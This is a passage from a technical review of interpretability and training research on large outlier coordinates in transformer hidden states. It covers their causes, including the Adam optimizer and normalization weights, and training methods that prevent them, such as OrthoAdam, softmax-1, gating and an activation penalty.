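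### Separating topics and using them

A coordinate can separate two topics without representing either. Coordinate 1046 helps distinguish mathematics from biology because mathematics questions contain more digits, and it would probably respond similarly to a table of football results. In the examples from Roh and colleagues, the prompt also names the subject in its first line, so a coordinate could differ between subjects by reacting only to that word and not to the question itself.

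A probe has the same weakness, because it can use any property that correlates with the label. Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the coordinate, but the result can be just as hard to interpret. Setting coordinate 334 to zero removes the differences between topic words and other words, which are only about 30, but it also removes a spike of 2,044 on the start marker and a constant level of over 100 on many other tokens. The resulting loss of accuracy could come entirely from removing the spike and the constant level, as in the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues studied.

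A more informative test would replace the value of coordinate 2106 on each biological term with its value on a mathematical term while the model answers a biology question. If accuracy fell, the model would depend on the difference between the two values. If it did not, the model might still need the coordinate, but only at its usual level.

Nalagatla came closer to such a test by flipping the signs, but not the magnitudes, of a category's coordinates in a running model. The logits of words in the category fell by 5 to 24 points on average, in five categories for each of four models. Flipping the same number of random coordinates, or coordinates belonging to a different category, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the sign pattern influences the output and is specific to the category. In Gemma, however, the edit was at the last layer, followed only by the final normalization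 and the unembedding, so it shows that the pattern affects the scores of those words, but not that any later layer uses it in further computation.

Probing a layer doesn't show whether flipping the signs there will have an effect. In Qwen3-32B, the signs identified categories about equally well at layers 48 and 60, with scores of 0.91 and 0.90. Flipping them suppressed the category at layer 60 but had no effect at layer 48. Nalagatla suggests that the layers between 48 and 60 rebuild the pattern from earlier context.

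A model may still use information even if ablating it has no effect. The flips worked only when they covered at least 200 to 500 coordinates, because with fewer, the unflipped coordinates outweighed the change. Flipping one coordinate had no measurable effect, even though the best single coordinate for a category separated its members from other words with an average score of 0.77 to 0.84.

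## Models trained without large outliers

If zeroing a coordinate ruins a trained model, that model relies on the coordinate, but a model trained differently might predict text just as well without it. BERT, for instance, lost little accuracy when researchers disabled its outliers before fine-tuning rather than after. Several teams have since trained language models from scratch with changes meant to stop outliers from forming, and most of these models predict text about as well as standard ones.

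The motive for training models without large outliers is mostly practical. Low-precision numbers make models cheaper to run, but in a simple 8-bit format the largest value determines the spacing between representable numbers. If the largest value is 1,000, the spacing is about 8, and any entry smaller than about 4 rounds to zero. Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022, when they found coordinates up to 20 times as large as any others. Zeroing these outliers, about 0.1% of the values, raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, so they kept the outlier coordinates in higher precision.

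### Why outliers line up with coordinates

The architecture gives little reason for any single coordinate to be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, explain why with a rotation argument. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Replace every hidden state h with Rh, every matrix W_out that writes to the residual stream with R W_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_in Rᵀ. Each block then computes

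(W_in Rᵀ)(R h) = W_in h

which is the same as before. The model gives the same output for every input, although every coordinate of the hidden state has changed. RMSNorm does not interfere, because rotation preserves a vector's length and one can multiply the weights γ into the next matrix beforehand.

A feature should therefore lie along an arbitrary direction and contribute a little to every coordinate. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a component of length 100 along a random direction typically changes each one by about 100/√1,280, or 2.8. If all 100 falls on one coordinate, something in the model or its training must favour the coordinate axes. Researchers say such a model has a *privileged basis*.

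To detect one, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest entries of a vector are:

kurtosis = average of (hⱼ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

The entries of a randomly oriented vector follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 999 entries of 1 or −1 and a single entry of 100 has a kurtosis of about 825. Some researchers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3. The team first suspected LayerNorm, which treats coordinates separately, but the outliers remained after they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates. They then considered rounding errors, which could make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so its predictions did not depend on keeping those values separate.

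They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both matched the standard model's loss, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared when the vectors were rotated back just before the feed-forward block. The model with independent rotations showed only small traces of them there. The alignment therefore seems to develop because all layers compute in the same coordinates.

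That left the optimizer, Adam, as the main suspect. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about η. If two weights have the gradient (3, 0), the step has length η. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (2.1, 2.1), so Adam moves both weights and the step is 41% longer. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step either way.

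### Changing the optimizer

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by elimination and did not claim to have proved its role. Caples and Neuhaus tested it in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024) by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around 0 with gradient descent plus momentum. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so a model of this size can do equally well without outliers. The experiment does not explain how Adam's scaling produces the alignment.

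In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed an optimizer, OrthoAdam, to keep Adam's speed without its preference for coordinate axes. It rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step, and rotates the step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax. This lets a head's weights sum to less than 1, so the head can attend to almost nothing without a sink. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, with kurtosis and largest values averaged over layers.

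| Softmax | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis: first token | Kurtosis: other tokens | Largest value: first token | Largest value: other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 22.7 | 175 | 144 | 1,134 | 968 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 | 4,285 | 433 |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 22.8 | 10 | 7 | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 mainly affected the first token, and OrthoAdam mainly affected the others, which suggests that massive activations and outlier dimensions have partly different causes. The effects overlapped, however, because the first token lost most of its remaining outliers only when softmax-1 and OrthoAdam were used together. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone had no effect. The kurtosis of the other tokens was 170 with either optimizer, but fell to 7 with both changes.

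The combination also worked in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. It reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to about 3 on the first token and from 352 to about 3 on the others, without worsening perplexity.

Like the optimizer, RMSNorm can favour coordinate axes. When Kaul and colleagues gave it the usual separate weight for each coordinate, the kurtosis was 381 even with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, compared with 3.0 with a single weight. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Muon, an optimizer that replaces the whole gradient matrix G = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ instead of scaling its entries individually.

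After 100 billion tokens of training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon run still used Adam for the embeddings, but using Muon there too only lowered the excess kurtosis to 361. It fell to 0.04 only when training combined Muon with a single-weight RMSNorm and extra learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding layers. That model averaged 41.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5% for the Adam model. It still had no large outliers when training was extended to one trillion tokens, although attention sinks remained.

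Changing only the optimizer was much more effective in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024). The optimizer was SOAP, which applies Adam's scaling in a rotated space that it adapts during training. SOAP lowered the kurtosis of a 125-million-parameter model from 61 to 5, on the paper's own scale where 1 means that all coordinates are equally large. It also improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. The model kept its ordinary LayerNorm in spite of these gains. The effect of an optimizer therefore depends on the rest of the training setup.

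Adam's dependence on the axes may also help training. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the weight space. Kaul and colleagues found only a small difference. Compared with models trained with Adam, their OrthoAdam models had at most 0.5 points higher perplexity with the standard softmax and about equal perplexity with softmax-1.

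### Outliers as a way to rescale

The rotation argument explains why alignment with a coordinate is surprising, but not why a model would have such large values. Qiu and colleagues think that they are useful because they enlarge the denominator of RMSNorm and so shrink all the other coordinates. If one coordinate accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most

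γ_max √(1 − r² + δ²r²)

where γ_max is the largest normalization weight and δ is the size of the outlier's own weight divided by γ_max. As δ is often close to 0, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit from 0.44 γ_max to 0.14 γ_max.

Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from this. One possibility is that a constant outlier, though it carries no information itself, can preserve information about the length of the other coordinates. RMSNorm normally gives all vectors the same length, which removes the difference between a long hidden state and a short one. Suppose the ordinary coordinates have a combined length of 10 on one token and 20 on another. After normalization, they have the same length if there is no outlier. With an additional coordinate fixed at 100, the second token's ordinary coordinates are 1.97 times as long as the first's.

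The team trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens to see what happens when this mechanism is unavailable. Some of the models had gated attention, which removes most of the need for attention sinks and massive activations.

| Training setup | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, values clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Training diverged |
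| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention and gated DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |

Clipping replaces any value above a threshold with the threshold. It made training diverge in the standard model, but with gated attention, even a threshold of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or perplexity by about 0.3%. Most of the instability therefore came from disrupting the attention sinks, and the outlier dimensions that remain with gated attention seem to contribute little. The paper does not report how much the loss varies between repeated runs.

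Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which cannot rescale one coordinate based on the value of another, did much more harm. It raised perplexity by about 29%, and the model trained stably only at a lower learning rate. Adding gates to the attention blocks and to DynamicTanh recovered nearly all of the lost performance, as expected if the model had lacked a way to rescale.

Other results show that normalization is less essential than this comparison suggests. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh that predicted text as well as their standard model. He, Noci and colleagues removed the normalization layers from the residual stream, shrank each block's output by a fixed factor, and normalized only the queries and keys. At seven billion parameters, their model matched the standard one over six billion tokens of training. Its kurtosis stayed below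 10, compared with over 600 for the standard model. Qiu and colleagues tried only four learning rates for DynamicTanh, so their poor result may partly reflect an unsuitable setup.

PreAffine and GatedNorm keep RMSNorm but supply the rescaling in other ways. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight before normalization, so a coordinate of ordinary size in the hidden state can become an outlier inside the normalization layer. In a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters, the outlier moved from the activations into PreAffine's weights. One of these weights reached 7.19, while the ordinary weight γ for the same coordinate was only 0.06.

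GatedNorm adds a gate after normalization. If y is the normalized vector, the output is

y′ = sigmoid(W_up swish(W_down y)) ⊙ y

where W_down compresses the vector to 16 numbers, swish is the same function as SiLU, and W_up expands the result again. Each coordinate thus gets its own factor between 0 and 1. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, with one mathematics benchmark responsible for 0.8 of the 2.1 points.

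The gate also gives the network a new kind of computation, so this gain does not prove that outliers were hurting performance. A simpler version, with one gate value for the whole vector, can only rescale it. This version reduced the outliers about as much but left performance close to the baseline. That supports the idea that the model was using outliers for rescaling and no longer needed them once the gate could do it.

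### Penalizing large values

In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) see extreme values as a mechanical by-product of training. They fed random noise into a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and still found values above 1,000, while real text in an untrained copy produced none above 10. The trained weights are therefore enough to create outliers, even without real text. But properties of text, such as word frequency, may still have led training to those weights.

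Their explanation starts from a simplified feed-forward block, y = BAx, without the nonlinear function. Let sᵢ be the singular values of A, with input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, and let w be the row of B that produces coordinate k. Then

yₖ = Σᵢ sᵢ (w·uᵢ)(vᵢ·x)

An extreme value appears if the input lies along one of the directions A strongly amplifies and w lies along the matching output direction. In an image model, the first such value was 880. The leading term alone gave 18.189 × (−9.1847) × (−5.6165), or 938, and adding the nonlinear function brought the estimate to 884. This accounts well for how the value arises in that block, but not for why training aligns the weights with these directions. The spike mechanism in Llama models is similar, since the weights there also line up with a particular input direction.

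To prevent the alignment, the team added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = 0.01 × average of (|h| / 3)⁴

The average covers all entries of the hidden states in all layers. An entry of 1.5 adds 0.06 to the sum being averaged, while an entry of 30 adds 10,000. In a model with 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, a single entry that reaches 3,000 in one layer of a 1,024-token text adds about 400 to the loss, which is normally around 3. The table shows the largest value seen at any point in training for GPT-2 models that the team trained in ordinary 16-bit precision.

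| Parameters | Largest value: standard | Largest value: with penalty | Perplexity: standard | Perplexity: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 823 | 17 | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| 350 million | 24,563 | 19 | 16.77 | 15.18 |
| 774 million | 32,361 | 18 | 14.78 | 13.79 |
| 1.6 billion | 32,889 | 19 | 13.84 | 12.39 |

The improvement in perplexity is probably too large to credit to the missing outliers. The standard runs with 350 and 774 million parameters collapsed, so the table gives their best results before the collapse. The gains in the other two models are also 7% to 10%, far more than Qiu and colleagues got from any change. The standard models may have trained poorly. On image classification, where the standard models trained normally, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The safer conclusion is that the penalty removes extreme values without lowering quality. At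 seven billion parameters, the team trained only in 8-bit precision. The standard model failed, and the largest value in the model with the penalty was 20.

These models stay below 20 without the divergence that clipping caused. One likely reason is that clipping blocks the gradient through any value above the threshold, while the penalty's gradient pushes the weights to produce smaller values.

A model trained with this penalty could also keep a dominant direction by spreading it over many coordinates. A vector of length L along one coordinate adds L⁴ to the sum of fourth powers. A vector of the same length spread evenly over d coordinates adds d(L/√d)⁴, or L⁴/d. In a model with 1,600 coordinates, this makes the penalty 1,600 times smaller. If every entry were 20, the vector would still have a length of 800. Liang and colleagues measured individual entries, so it is unclear whether their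 models have such a direction.

### By-product, function or both

*S2D* (2026) argues that dominant directions carry meaning but that their extreme size is mostly an artifact of optimization. Part of its evidence is that rotating the basis removes outliers without any loss in performance, but a rotation does not shorten any vector. In the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream lacked large values only because its coordinates no longer matched those in which the blocks computed.

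Kurtosis can fall either because an outlier became shorter or because it no longer points along a coordinate axis. In some of the shorter training runs by Kaul and colleagues, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam lowered the largest value from 432 to 43.5. A component of length 432 along a random direction in 768 dimensions has a largest entry of about 50, so the dominant direction could still be there at nearly its full length. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest value on the first token fell from 56,798 to 182. Spreading the original spike evenly over 2,000 coordinates would still leave entries of about 1,270, so the spike must have become much shorter. Reporting p₁, the largest share of the total squared length that lies along any single direction, would avoid the ambiguity because rotation does not change it.

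The evidence makes sense if the outliers' alignment with individual coordinates and their size have different explanations. Adam and separate normalization weights for each coordinate bias training towards individual coordinates, which would explain the alignment. Large values can help a model build attention sinks or rescale its hidden states, which would explain the size, but gates and other designs can do the same. On this account, outliers are needed only in models without a better alternative, and the optimizer influences which form they take.

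The last layer may be a separate case. He, Noci and colleagues found similar kurtosis there with and without normalization layers, and suspect that the prediction task is partly responsible. This would make sense for the coordinates that favour frequent words, since every language model has to represent word frequency. But a model could represent it along any direction, not necessarily a coordinate axis, because rotating the final hidden state and the unembedding matrix together leaves the logits unchanged.

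### Whether similarity of meaning reads better

The training experiments above measured loss, benchmark scores, activation sizes and accuracy in low precision. They did not test whether cosine similarity agrees better with human judgments in models without outliers. Such an improvement seems plausible, given how strongly single coordinates distort the scores in BERT and GPT-2, but low kurtosis does not guarantee it. Rotating two vectors does not change their cosine:

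(Ra)·(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a·b

A model that spreads a dominant direction over all coordinates would therefore have the same similarity scores as one that keeps it in a single coordinate. Standardizing each coordinate might help less in the first model, because no coordinate would stand out.

He, Noci and colleagues come closest to a test. If X holds n hidden states as rows, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and K is their version of kurtosis, then

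n²d K + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ_{a,b} (xₐ·x_b)²

The right-hand side sums the squared dot products between all pairs of hidden states. High kurtosis therefore requires large dot products, but large dot products can also come with a large second term on the left. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between hidden states peaked at above 0.8. Shrinking the output of each block lowered both kurtosis and similarity.

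Lower average similarity means less anisotropy, but it does not show that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "invoice". Park and colleagues trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with their outlier-free method, and these models would be well suited to a direct test. Comparing each model's agreement with human ratings of word similarity before and after subtracting the average vector would show whether training without outliers brings out meaning that readout removal would otherwise have to recover.
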